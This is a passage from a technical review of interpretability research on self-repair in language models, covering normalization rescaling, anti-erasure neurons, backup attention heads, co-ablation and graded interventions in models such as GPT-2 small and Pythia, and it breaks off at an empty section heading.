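Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation lowers the normalization factor by about 2%, so S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Without rescaling it would have changed by −0.5, so self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the head's contribution. The 2% change has a large effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is 20 times the head's contribution.

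If S/S′ were 1.06, the logit would change by 0.6 − 0.53 = +0.07. The correct token would then score higher without the head than with it, even though no other component had compensated for the head. This can account for some of the overcorrection that Rushing and Nanda observed.

The factor falls because it measures the size of the residual stream. When a head strongly predicts the right token, other components are probably predicting it too, so their outputs point in similar directions. Removing one output makes the sum smaller, and a substitute from unrelated text is unlikely to make up the difference. Choosing the tokens where a head has its largest direct effect makes this overlap more common.

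How often the normalization factor falls also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M that Rushing and Nanda picked as a clear example, the factor fell on about 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the factor fixed.

Rescaling requires no information about the answer, because it multiplies every token's score by the same number. (Scores are measured relative to the average over the vocabulary, since adding a constant to all of them would not affect the probabilities.) Rescaling can make the model more confident in the top-scoring token, but it can't change which token that is. If an ablation has already put the wrong name ahead of the right one, rescaling widens the gap.

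To estimate how much rescaling matters, Rushing and Nanda took the total self-repair on each token and subtracted the changes in all later heads and MLP layers. They attributed the remainder to normalization and expressed it as a share of the ablated head's direct effect. This share averaged around 30% in many layers.

They warn against treating this as a precise figure. Some of the shares were so extreme that each had to be capped between 0% and 100% before averaging. An average of 30% could therefore mean that rescaling restores about 30% of the direct effect on a typical token, or that it restores all of the effect or more on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

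The 30% is also a share of the direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits, total self-repair is 0.3 and rescaling supplies 0.15, then rescaling accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. Later estimates from other settings are mostly lower. For example, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) attributes at most 0.21 logits to normalization in GPT-2 XL.

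Normalization also makes direct effects harder to measure. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of measuring what a head in GPT-2 small adds to the correct token's logit. The usual method holds the normalization factor fixed, while the other subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculates the factor. On average, the two estimates differed by about 49% of the size of the effect.

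Baroni and colleagues then briefly retrained the GPT-2 models to work without this kind of normalization, and the discrepancy disappeared. The retrained models predicted text almost as well as before. This supports the view that rescaling is a side effect of normalization and not something these models need.

### Anti-erasure neurons

Rescaling leaves much of the self-repair in earlier layers unexplained. Rushing and Nanda looked for the rest in the MLP layers, where McGrath and colleagues had seen cancellation weaken after an ablation.

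Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It is a form of release, like the way the copy-suppression heads respond when the name movers are ablated.

Self-repair here depends on a causal link between the two components. If the later one had been subtracting 0.7 because of something else in the text, it would still subtract 0.7 after the ablation. The logit would then fall by the full 1.0, from 0.3 to −0.7, with no self-repair.

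An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so the same measurements work for single neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. This neuron usually had a negative effect on the correct token in the intact model, and the effect became less negative after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually had a positive effect on the correct token, so calling it an "erasure MLP", as McGrath and colleagues did with such layers, can be misleading.

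A few neurons often did much of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet after one late head was ablated, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

A handful of neurons may not explain all of the self-repair in these results, because Rushing and Nanda picked the top neurons after seeing how much each had changed, and in a layer of thousands some will always have changed a lot in the right direction. They estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's self-repair. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron typically had a negative effect before the ablation.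 The others on the list were probably recruited, meaning that they repaired the loss by contributing more.

A neuron that pushes against the right answer is not unusual. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions for and against the predicted token in 18 models. The contributions against it were typically seven times as large as the net amount in its favour. Oskin regards most of this opposition as routine upkeep of the residual stream rather than support for a competing answer. The evidence for anti-erasure therefore rests on how the neurons respond to the ablation, not on their negative effect in the intact model.

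### What the logits leave out

Both studies show that compensation occurs in models of different sizes and families, and they identify the late components that produce it. Because they measured direct effects, they do not show how a model responds when it loses information that only later components would have used. For example, if a later head depends on an earlier head to mark a name as the subject of a sentence, and the earlier head is ablated, another head might restore the mark without changing its own direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this focus also explains why researchers had found compensating components only in late layers, since direct effects are a poorer guide to what a component does the further it is from the output.

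Even some components near the output influence it in ways that their direct effects do not capture. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layer whose outputs lie mostly in directions that the output weights map to almost zero. These neurons have little direct effect on any token, but they change the size of the residual stream, which changes the model's confidence through the final normalization.

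It is also unclear whether a component that responds has the lost information. As in the example of Ana's red car, a later layer that raises the score of "baseball" may have retrieved the fact from Honus Wagner's name or relied on the words "plays the sport of", which make "baseball" a good guess for any athlete.

The 1,209 prompts have many different answers, so a fixed preference for a few common words is unlikely to explain all of the compensation. But a layer can narrow down the answer from the wording of the question without any information about the person. A layer that compensates by cancelling less needs even less information, since it only has to react to whichever token the other layers are predicting. McGrath and colleagues did not establish what the responding heads were reacting to. They also left open whether the Hydra effect replaces information that later layers would have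 used or only restores the score, and thought answering this would require ablating several components at once.

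## Removing components together and freezing the ones that respond

Ablating components one at a time can miss a backup that contributes only when another component fails, because removing the backup from the intact model changes nothing. To find it, an experimenter has to remove the component it stands in for, and then either remove the backup as well or stop it from responding.

### Interactions between components

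Suppose heads A and B can each supply 2 logits in favour of the right answer, and the model needs only one of them. Removing A costs nothing because B supplies the 2 logits, and removing B costs nothing because A does. Removing both costs 2. The pairwise interaction measures the damage that the separate ablations miss:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

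In this example it is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. Other arrangements give other values:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 1 independently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either head is enough to supply 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Supplying 2 takes both heads | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| A adds 2 and B responds by subtracting 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that two heads back each other up. In the last row, B opposes A, as the negative name movers oppose the name movers in GPT-2 small. Ablating each head separately distinguishes this case from redundancy, because removing B alone improves the answer.

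When either head is enough to produce the answer, the pair works like an OR gate. Gong and colleagues cite *Rethinking circuit completeness in language models* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which showed that standard searches for circuits can omit such redundant paths. Chen and colleagues recovered them by combining ablation with the reverse operation, which starts from a run in which neither head carries the right information and restores the normal output of one. With an OR gate, restoring either head brings back the answer, although ablating either one alone does no harm. If the answer needs both heads, ablating one is enough to lose it, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

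Interactions also complicate measurements of single components. According to *The curse of multiple mediators* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2026), the effect measured by patching one component includes interaction effects whenever that component's role depends on others. In those cases, a head's measured effect partly reflects what other heads do.

### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that the usual measurements on an intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing. Their proof uses a model small enough to write down:

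logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is a push towards the right answer. The primary component sets q to 1, and removing it sets q to 0. The backup's activation, b, is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the experimenter ablates it. A third component, n, also has an activation of 1, but it does not appear in the formula.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing. Ablating n changes nothing either. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a component, is zero for both, and their activations are equal. Any score based only on ablation effects, gradients and activations must therefore rate the two components the same.

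Once the primary component is gone, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. Ablating the backup now removes the whole push w, while ablating n still does nothing.

The proof applies to a completely dormant backup and to measurements that treat each component separately. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant, so measurements of the intact model may show more about them than this worst case suggests.

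### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups in practice, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads, S. They call the method conditional co-ablation:

score of a head = size of its effect with S removed − size of its effect with S present

The "size" is the variance of the resulting logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it, so computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A head scores zero if it never matters or if it matters equally in both conditions. A backup scores above zero. A head that was opposing S tends to score below zero, because it has less to oppose once S is gone. The method therefore targets recruitment and tends to miss release.

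Removing all of S at once reveals backups that pairwise tests miss. Suppose any one of heads A, B and C is enough to supply 2 logits. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so all three pairwise interactions are zero, but removing all three lowers the output by 2 logits. If S consists of A and B, removing it raises the effect of ablating C from 0 to 2 logits. Gong and colleagues prove that this change always equals the sum of C's interactions with the members of S, including pairs, triples and larger groups.

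They tested the method on GPT-2 small, using the three name movers as S, to see whether it ranked the eight documented backup name movers above the other 133 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best baseline importance score from the intact model reached 0.665, and measuring effects only after the knockout reached 0.758. Most of the improvement came from comparing effects in the intact model with effects after the knockout. A version limited to pairwise interactions reached 0.927, so larger groups added little in this circuit. The top eight heads included only four of the documented backups, and the top 20 included six.

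A general disturbance might also have made the backups more important. To check, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal reduced the margin, and in how much it changed the output. With these sets as S, the AUC averaged about 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. Rescaling does not explain the result either, because holding the normalization factors at their intact values raised the AUC to 0.983.

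However, some measurements of the intact model were useful. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with the size of the name movers' output, and reached 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" reached 0.96, although this requires knowing what a name mover does. Both measures use information that the proof excludes, and neither shows that a head's effect on the answer grows when the name movers are removed.

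### How much of the repair the named backups supply

Gong and colleagues also measured what each group of heads contributed directly to the margin before and after the knockout:

| | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Whole model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

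The model lost 2.52 logits of direct contribution, but its margin fell by only 0.28, so by the self-repair formula it made up 2.24 logits, or 89% of the loss. The documented backups supplied only about half of the heads' response. The rest came from heads outside the list, including the two negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues had attributed 39% of self-repair to those two heads, so much of this second half is probably release. Rescaling may also account for some of both halves, since Gong and colleagues calculated each contribution with the normalization factor from its own run.

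Removing heads together shows how much the model relies on the backups after the knockout. Ablating the eleven name movers and backups one at a time does a total of 0.67 logits of damage, while ablating all eleven together does 1.30, or 1.9 times as much. Ablating only the name movers does 0.28 logits of damage, and ablating only the backups does 0.30. The remaining damage, about 0.72 logits, comes from the interaction between the two groups.

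Even then the model kept about half its margin and chose the right name on 71% of the prompts, so components on neither list were still carrying some information about the name to the output.

### Freezing the response

Ablating a backup removes both what it was already contributing and what it adds in response to the loss of the name movers. Freezing removes only this response, because the experimenter ablates the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run.

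Gong and colleagues found that freezing the eight backups lowered the margin by 0.57 logits, which would bring it from 2.29 to about 1.72. This is causal evidence that the backups' response supports the answer. The drop is about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had gained, which is not surprising because other heads could still compensate for the freeze and the final normalization could still rescale the frozen outputs.

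The 0.57 must also come from only six of the eight heads. The knockout does not alter the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, so freezing them changes nothing. Ablating them can still do more damage after the knockout than before it, because later components may use the same output differently.

Freezing other sets of eight heads often did more damage. The damage was 0.90 for the eight that ranked highest in conditional co-ablation and 1.36 for eight chosen by a gradient-based score, although none of the latter was a documented backup. A head can do a lot of damage when frozen without being a backup. For example, a frozen negative name mover would keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength after the heads that predicted "Mary" were removed, which would hurt the answer even though the head had never supplied it. Freezing shows that a head's response matters, but not whether the head was recruited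 to support the answer or just stopped opposing it.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether their top eight heads act as the circuit's missing part. In a version of the completeness test, adding them to a circuit without backups reduced the discrepancy between the circuit and the whole model from 0.47 to 0.24 logits, while the documented circuit had a discrepancy of 0.30. But adding eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the knockout reduced the discrepancy to 0.18, although only one was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore match the size of the model's response while containing the wrong heads.

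For their other check, they removed the top eight heads along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 logits, modestly better than the 1.24 for randomly chosen heads.

### The larger interaction is with the opposing heads

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) repeated the group knockouts with mean ablation instead of the zero ablation Gong and colleagues had used. On the original sentence template, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869. Independent effects would have added up to 0.813, so the interaction was about 1.06.

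The name movers interacted even more strongly with the negative name movers. On average over eight combinations of wording and name order, removing the two negative heads raised the margin by 2.27 when the name movers were present, but by only 0.44 when the name movers had been removed. The difference, 1.83, is the size of the interaction, compared with 1.08 between name movers and backups in the same sentences. The interaction with the negative heads was the larger of the two in all eight combinations, and also with zero ablation. It reflects copy suppression rather than redundancy.

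Erramilli then tried to predict the margin for 239 combinations of removed heads. A model that only added up the separate effects was off by 0.386 logits on average. Including the interaction between name movers and backups reduced the error only to 0.377, whereas including the interaction between name movers and negative heads reduced it to 0.259. Backup behaviour is easy to see when a whole group is missing, but many of the combinations removed only part of each group.

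Interaction terms are sometimes unnecessary. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model, Erramilli added eight directions to the residual stream in varying amounts and measured the model's tendency to refuse a request. The sum of the separate effects explained 98% of the variation in that tendency, and including all 28 pairwise terms brought no detectable improvement. These interventions were small additions rather than ablations, so they may have been too weak to trigger compensation.

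### Induction heads and redundant copying

Induction heads are a starker case of redundancy than name movers. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed them from several models. (This is not the Wang who led the work on the Mary and John circuit.) Each test text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens are impossible to guess, so any improvement in predicting the second copy must come from the first. Wang measured how much of that improvement each ablation eliminated.

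The five heads with the clearest induction pattern were the obvious ones to remove. Removing all five from GPT-2 large, which has 720 heads, eliminated only 3.6% of the improvement. The model was still copying the earlier tokens, so it was plainly not split with respect to them.

Wang also removed larger groups of heads. Wang grouped heads when the directions an earlier head writes in the residual stream matched unusually well with the directions a later head reads from. This grouping used only the weights and no information about which heads perform induction. The table shows results for the group in each model that contained most or all of the five induction heads.

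| Share of copying destroyed | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Rest of the group | 72.9% | 75.4% | 102.0% |
| Whole group | 94.7% | 93.4% | 108.5% |
| Random heads outside the group, same number | 2.4% | 2.0% | 23.9% |

Shares above 100% mean that the model predicted the second copy worse than the first.

The rest of the group in GPT-2 small consists of 25 heads, including 4.11, a previous-token head. Removing 4.11 alone reduced copying by 1.9%, and removing the other 24 reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%, far more than the 15.4% sum of the two separate effects.

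The five induction heads and the other 25 show the opposite pattern. Their separate effects add up to 134%, but removing all 30 heads destroyed only 95%. We would expect this if copying needs both groups, as in the table's earlier example of two heads that are both required. Part of the overlap is unavoidable, though, because little is left to destroy after the first large lesion.

Wang did not measure whether the remaining heads changed what they contributed. Some may have responded to the loss, while others may already have been doing enough copying. The 3.6% therefore demonstrates redundancy but doesn't measure how much of it is self-repair. Freezing the remaining heads would separate their response to the loss from the copying they were already doing.

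### Results beyond the known circuits

Only GPT-2 small's name movers have a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues needed another way to judge their method in other cases. They removed a set of heads, froze each remaining head in turn and counted any further loss as that head's share of the repair. They did this for name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, using three kinds of prompt for each.

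The two rankings agreed only weakly, averaging 0.123 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was positive in 11 of the 12 cases and ranged from 0.20 for the name movers to 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads. One reason may be release, in which a head stops opposing the answer. Freezing counts such a head as part of the repair, whereas conditional co-ablation tends to rank it low.

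They also removed the four strongest induction heads from each of eight other models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and then removed ten more heads chosen by various methods. The ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in every model, about 6.7 times as much on average. Heads chosen by a gradient-based score computed on the intact model averaged 6.9 times as much, so the clear advantage of conditional co-ablation in GPT-2 small did not carry over to this test.

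### What joint ablation cannot settle

Conditional co-ablation can only find the backups of a set of components that the analyst has already chosen. The set does not have to be complete, since supplying only one of the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.94, as good as supplying all three. Including the wrong heads matters more than leaving out correct ones, since adding four unrelated heads to the correct three reduced the AUC to 0.74.

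Without such a starting set, the search quickly becomes unmanageable. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. One way to reduce the work is to remove many components at once in different combinations and calculate which interactions best explain the results. Erramilli tried this on an artificial system with 64 components, which form 2,016 pairs, and recovered the important effects with 64 to 72 measurements. However, only four of the possible effects were real, and the calculation relies on real effects being few. A language model with many overlapping backups may not meet that condition.

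Removing many heads at once can also damage a model so badly that the result is weak evidence about what those heads do. In GPT-2 large, Wang ablated a group of 184 heads, a quarter of the total, which also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-Neo, another small model, removing the chosen group of 32 heads eliminated all of the copying, but removing 32 random heads from outside the group eliminated 64% of it. Wang treats the GPT-Neo result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

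Restoring a head may not resolve the ambiguity. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes lesions in 11 models that make their output resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The researchers added heads to each lesion until a classifier labeled the model's story aphasic, then restored every head whose removal was not needed for the effect. One lesion in Llama-2-13B contained 101 heads and reduced the story of Cinderella to a few broken phrases.

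They then restored one head at a time while the model read its instructions. For a typical lesion, this stopped the aphasia-like speech for 83% of the heads. But 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled text of a kind that people with aphasia do not produce, and only 13% resembled normal speech, so the result doesn't show that each of these heads carried part of the missing language ability. Removing a random direction from the residual stream also stopped the aphasia-like speech in nearly every case, again mostly by scrambling it.

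## Graded interventions: are backups recruited, or is opposition released?

GPT-2 small still predicts "Mary" after its name movers are ablated. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components researchers call backups already opposed the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they opposed. They reject the usual description, that backup heads take over. In their account, nothing in the model detects the loss or switches on in response.

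An ordinary ablation can't show whether backups are recruited or opposition is released, because it compares only two states, which fit a gradual response as well as a sudden one. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened a component gradually, then reversed it, and measured how later components responded at each stage.

### The dose axis

The method needs pairs of texts that differ only in what the model has to judge. A pair might consist of the true statement "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of baseball" and the same sentence ending in "hockey". Suppose a neuron that helps to produce the verdict has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint, 4, favours neither verdict. The dose measures how far the experimenter has moved the neuron from that midpoint:

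dose = (activation the experimenter sets − midpoint) ÷ (half of: this text's normal activation − its partner's)

For the true statement, the divisor is (6 − 2) ÷ 2 = 2. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of +1, the intact state. Setting it to 4 gives 0, the neutral state, in which the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. Setting it to 2 gives −1, the inverted state, in which it carries the false statement's signal. Doses below −1 make the wrong signal stronger than either statement does.

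Every ordinary ablation also has a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Setting this neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which would reverse the neuron's signal. On the false statement the divisor is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +2, twice the normal signal for the right answer.

The average dose under mean ablation is about 0 if the reference texts include equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose can be large on pairs where the neuron's two activations are close together, because the divisor is small. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1. Resample ablation with texts from the same collection gives a true statement a dose near +1 or near −1 with roughly equal probability, depending on whether the substitute comes from a true or a false statement. Differences in dose may therefore explain some of the token-to-token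 scatter that Rushing and Nanda saw.

### A straight line or a switch

Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later component's contribution changes in proportion to the dose:

E = own + γ × dose

E is the component's contribution to the margin. The term "own" is its contribution at dose 0, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the component responds to the signal. They call a component with a positive γ a relay, because it passes the signal on and contributes less as the signal weakens. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens.

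For a component with own = 0.2 and γ = −1.0, the law gives these values:

| Dose | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 0.2 − 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.2 − 0 | 0.2 |
| −1 (inverted) | 0.2 + 1.0 | 1.2 |

Only the input changes from row to row, while own and γ stay the same. But because the component goes from opposing the right answer in the first row to supporting it in the second, an experimenter who saw only those two rows might naturally conclude that it had been recruited as a backup.

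A component that switched on when it detected damage would stay at −0.8 until the signal fell below some threshold, then jump. At a dose of +0.5, the law predicts −0.3, but a switch that had not reached its threshold would still be at −0.8, so a straight line through the intermediate doses is evidence against a switch. The evidence is weaker in this experiment because each point is an average over many texts, and a component that switched at a different dose on each text would also look gradual on average.

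### True-or-false verdicts in four models

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read a statement and had to answer "True" or "False". The researchers measured the margin between the two answers, using only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

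They studied 97 "directions", a term they used for both individual neurons and individual directions in the output of attention heads and MLP layers. To choose them, they used the weights to list the words each candidate promotes and the words it suppresses, and kept those with words such as "true", "wrong" or "genuine" near the top of either list.

One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models formed what they call the core. Inverting the core reduced the margin by 52.7% to 56.6%, and they count this as the core's share of the effect. This overstates the share, because inverting every component would reduce the margin by 200%, since the model would then give each statement its partner's verdict. Relative to that maximum, the core accounts for a little over a quarter of the effect.

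Of the 97 directions, 81 come after a core neuron and can respond to it. The researchers measured a direction's contribution at a given dose by replacing its activation with the one it had on the partner statement and recording how much of the margin disappeared. Later components could still change in response, so the measurement includes indirect effects that earlier studies of self-repair left out.

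The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions (52 counterweights and 16 relays). These directions therefore respond to the core, but a nonzero slope doesn't show that the response is linear. To test linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model. Slightly bent curves did better still, so the response is smooth and close to linear, but not exactly linear. Most responses levelled off past −1.

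The strongest counterweight in Qwen is a clear case of release. It lowered the margin by about 2.9 logits in the intact model, by about 1.8 at dose 0 according to its fitted line, and by a measured 0.5 at dose −1. It supported the right answer only at doses more extreme than any text in the experiment produced. The strongest counterweights in the other three models also have a negative own term, so they too still opposed the right answer, though less, when the core's signal was gone.

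The weights provide some independent support. A direction tended to have a steeper slope, positive or negative, when the weights it uses to read the residual stream more closely matched what the core writes, as we would expect if the response comes from a permanent connection. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, the match predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, so it is not specific to the response to damage.

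Rescaling by the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate can still be right for deletion, which usually shrinks the residual stream. Inverting a neuron puts a signal back in, so the stream doesn't have to shrink.

All these results come from one task and one answer position. The directions were also selected, and Ahmad and colleagues say the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to that selection. Their search would have missed a backup with no obvious connection to words about truth.

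### A negative slope does not always mean opposition

A component with a negative γ contributes more when the core's signal is weaker, but it does not necessarily oppose the right answer. If its own term is large enough, it supports the answer at every dose from +1 to −1. Such a component is recruited as the core weakens, even though its response is linear.

Several of the 52 counterweights fit this description. One neuron in Mistral has an own term of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its line predicts that it contributes almost nothing in the intact model, but about 0.1 at dose 0 and about 0.19 at dose −1. Earlier researchers would have called it a dormant backup.

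The same is true of the hypothetical backup that Gong and colleagues used to prove that a dormant component can look irrelevant. In their formula, the backup adds (1 − q) × w to the right answer, where q is the state of the primary component. As q falls from 1 to 0, the backup's contribution rises linearly from 0 to w. With q as the dose, this backup has an own term of w and a slope of −w, so it would count as a counterweight although it never opposes anything.

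The own term also helps show whether information has taken another route. At dose 0 the core is in the same state for the true statement and the false one, so a direction that still favours the right answer must receive the distinction from somewhere else. A contribution that becomes positive only at −1 is weaker evidence of another route, because the core then signals the wrong answer and merely opposing that signal helps the right one.

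### The name task again

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2 small, using heads that other researchers had already labelled. They applied graded interventions to two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, using 300 pairs of sentences in which the two names are swapped. Ten heads in their version of the circuit are in later layers, so they can respond to the interventions.

Seven of the ten fitted the law, all with negative slopes:

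| Head | Label | Slope (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | not among the eight documented backups | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 |

Ahmad and colleagues label 11.6 a backup as well, although it is not on the list that Wang and colleagues published in 2022.

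Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has a slope seven times as steep as the next steepest. This agrees with the earlier finding that it lowers a name's score in response to the name movers. But head 10.0 is a name mover and raises the score of "Mary" in the intact model. Its negative slope means that 9.6 and 9.9 normally reduce its contribution.

The documented backups also seem to be held back rather than opposed to the answer. As a group they already supported the answer before the knockout, and they attend less to "Mary" when the name movers predict that name. The weights are consistent with this. Slopes were steeper for heads whose queries closely matched the core's output (a rank correlation of 0.82), but showed no such relationship with how closely the heads' keys and values matched it.

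Of the three heads that did not fit, backups 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, and negative name mover 11.10 had a curved one. Ahmad and colleagues traced the curve to the other negative name mover, 10.7. When they dosed 10.7 along with the two name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the law harder to refute, because an analyst can attribute almost any curve to a component missing from the core.

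The fits depend heavily on the intact run. Without it, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and one head did qualify even though it comes before the name movers and so can't respond to them.

### Layers that correct the one before

If opposition is already present before an ablation, it should be visible in intact models. Patrawala and colleagues found an example in five of seven model families, where adjacent layers' outputs cancel. In Llama, the similarity between adjacent layers' outputs on different tokens averaged almost exactly zero, so the cancellation depends on what the previous layer has just written rather than on a general tendency of the layers to write in opposite directions.

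When they scaled the previous layer's output from zero to double in small steps, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly. At zero, the opposition often turned into support, resembling a component with a negative slope and a positive own term in the linear law. So a gradual response can end in recruitment here too.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the cancellation has an ordinary use. One layer might write several possible readings of a token, such as the "202" in "1,808,202", and the next layer might use context to remove the wrong ones. They have not tested this.

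This correction is probably not the same thing as the counterweights. It occurs between neighbouring layers, whereas the strongest counterweight in each of the four models sits three to eleven layers after the nearest core neuron. It is also absent from GPT-2, which still self-repairs, and from Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain its absence in both families.

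### How much release can explain

A component can release only as much opposition as it was exerting. Gupta and colleagues used this limit to separate the two kinds of repair in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on the name task. In the intact model, the copy-suppression heads subtracted 0.41 logits from the margin. When the researchers ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the model made up 0.97 logits of the loss:

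| Source of repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads subtracting less | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and MLP layers | 0.51 |
| Final normalization | 0.14 |

By then, the copy-suppression heads had released more than three quarters of their opposition. With twenty or more heads ablated, the other heads and MLP layers contributed at least twice as much repair as the copy-suppression heads did. This is some of the best evidence for recruitment, but part of the 0.51 may be released opposition, because it is a net figure for every remaining component and some of those may also have been opposing the answer.

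Backups do more when an experimenter removes more of the primary components, but this is not decisive evidence for recruitment, because the linear law also predicts a larger response to a larger loss. In Gemma, Ahmad and colleagues measured the average response of 12 opposing directions. Inverting the two core neurons separately produced responses of 0.34 and 0.13, and inverting both produced 0.43, close to the sum of 0.47.

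The freezing results of Gong and colleagues have a similar ambiguity, since freezing a component that only releases its opposition would remove repair too.

Compensation can also occur when a component is damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M at much lower precision. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the margin fell by only 0.54. This result could come from a switch with a low enough threshold or from a response that grows with the damage.

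### An experiment that would divide the two sides

Both sides can accept that the connections behind self-repair exist in the intact model, that many components respond gradually, and that some of these reduce their opposition while others add support. They still disagree about whether any component fails to respond to small losses but activates after a large one. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating. They say their results do not rule it out, and that finding it would refute their broader conjecture about what ablation studies record as compensation.

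The three possibilities look alike after a deletion. In this example, each component's contribution rises by 0.8 between dose +1 and dose 0:

| | Dose +1 | Dose +0.5 | Dose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Gradual recruitment | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gating | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The intact run distinguishes release from gradual recruitment and gating, and the intermediate dose distinguishes those two from each other. In a real model, an experimenter could start with the components that conditional co-ablation identifies, since it selects them for becoming important after a loss, regardless of the words they promote. The experimenter would then lower the whole primary set from +1 to 0 in small steps and measure each candidate on each pair of texts separately, so that averaging could not hide a threshold. The experimenter would also have to hold fixed any other components that respond,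 because they could make a linear response nonlinear, as 10.7 did to the response of 11.10.

Heads 10.1 and 10.6 in GPT-2 small would be good candidates to test first. Both are documented backups, but neither responded measurably when Ahmad and colleagues applied graded interventions to only two of the three name movers.

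## Comparisons across model size and over training

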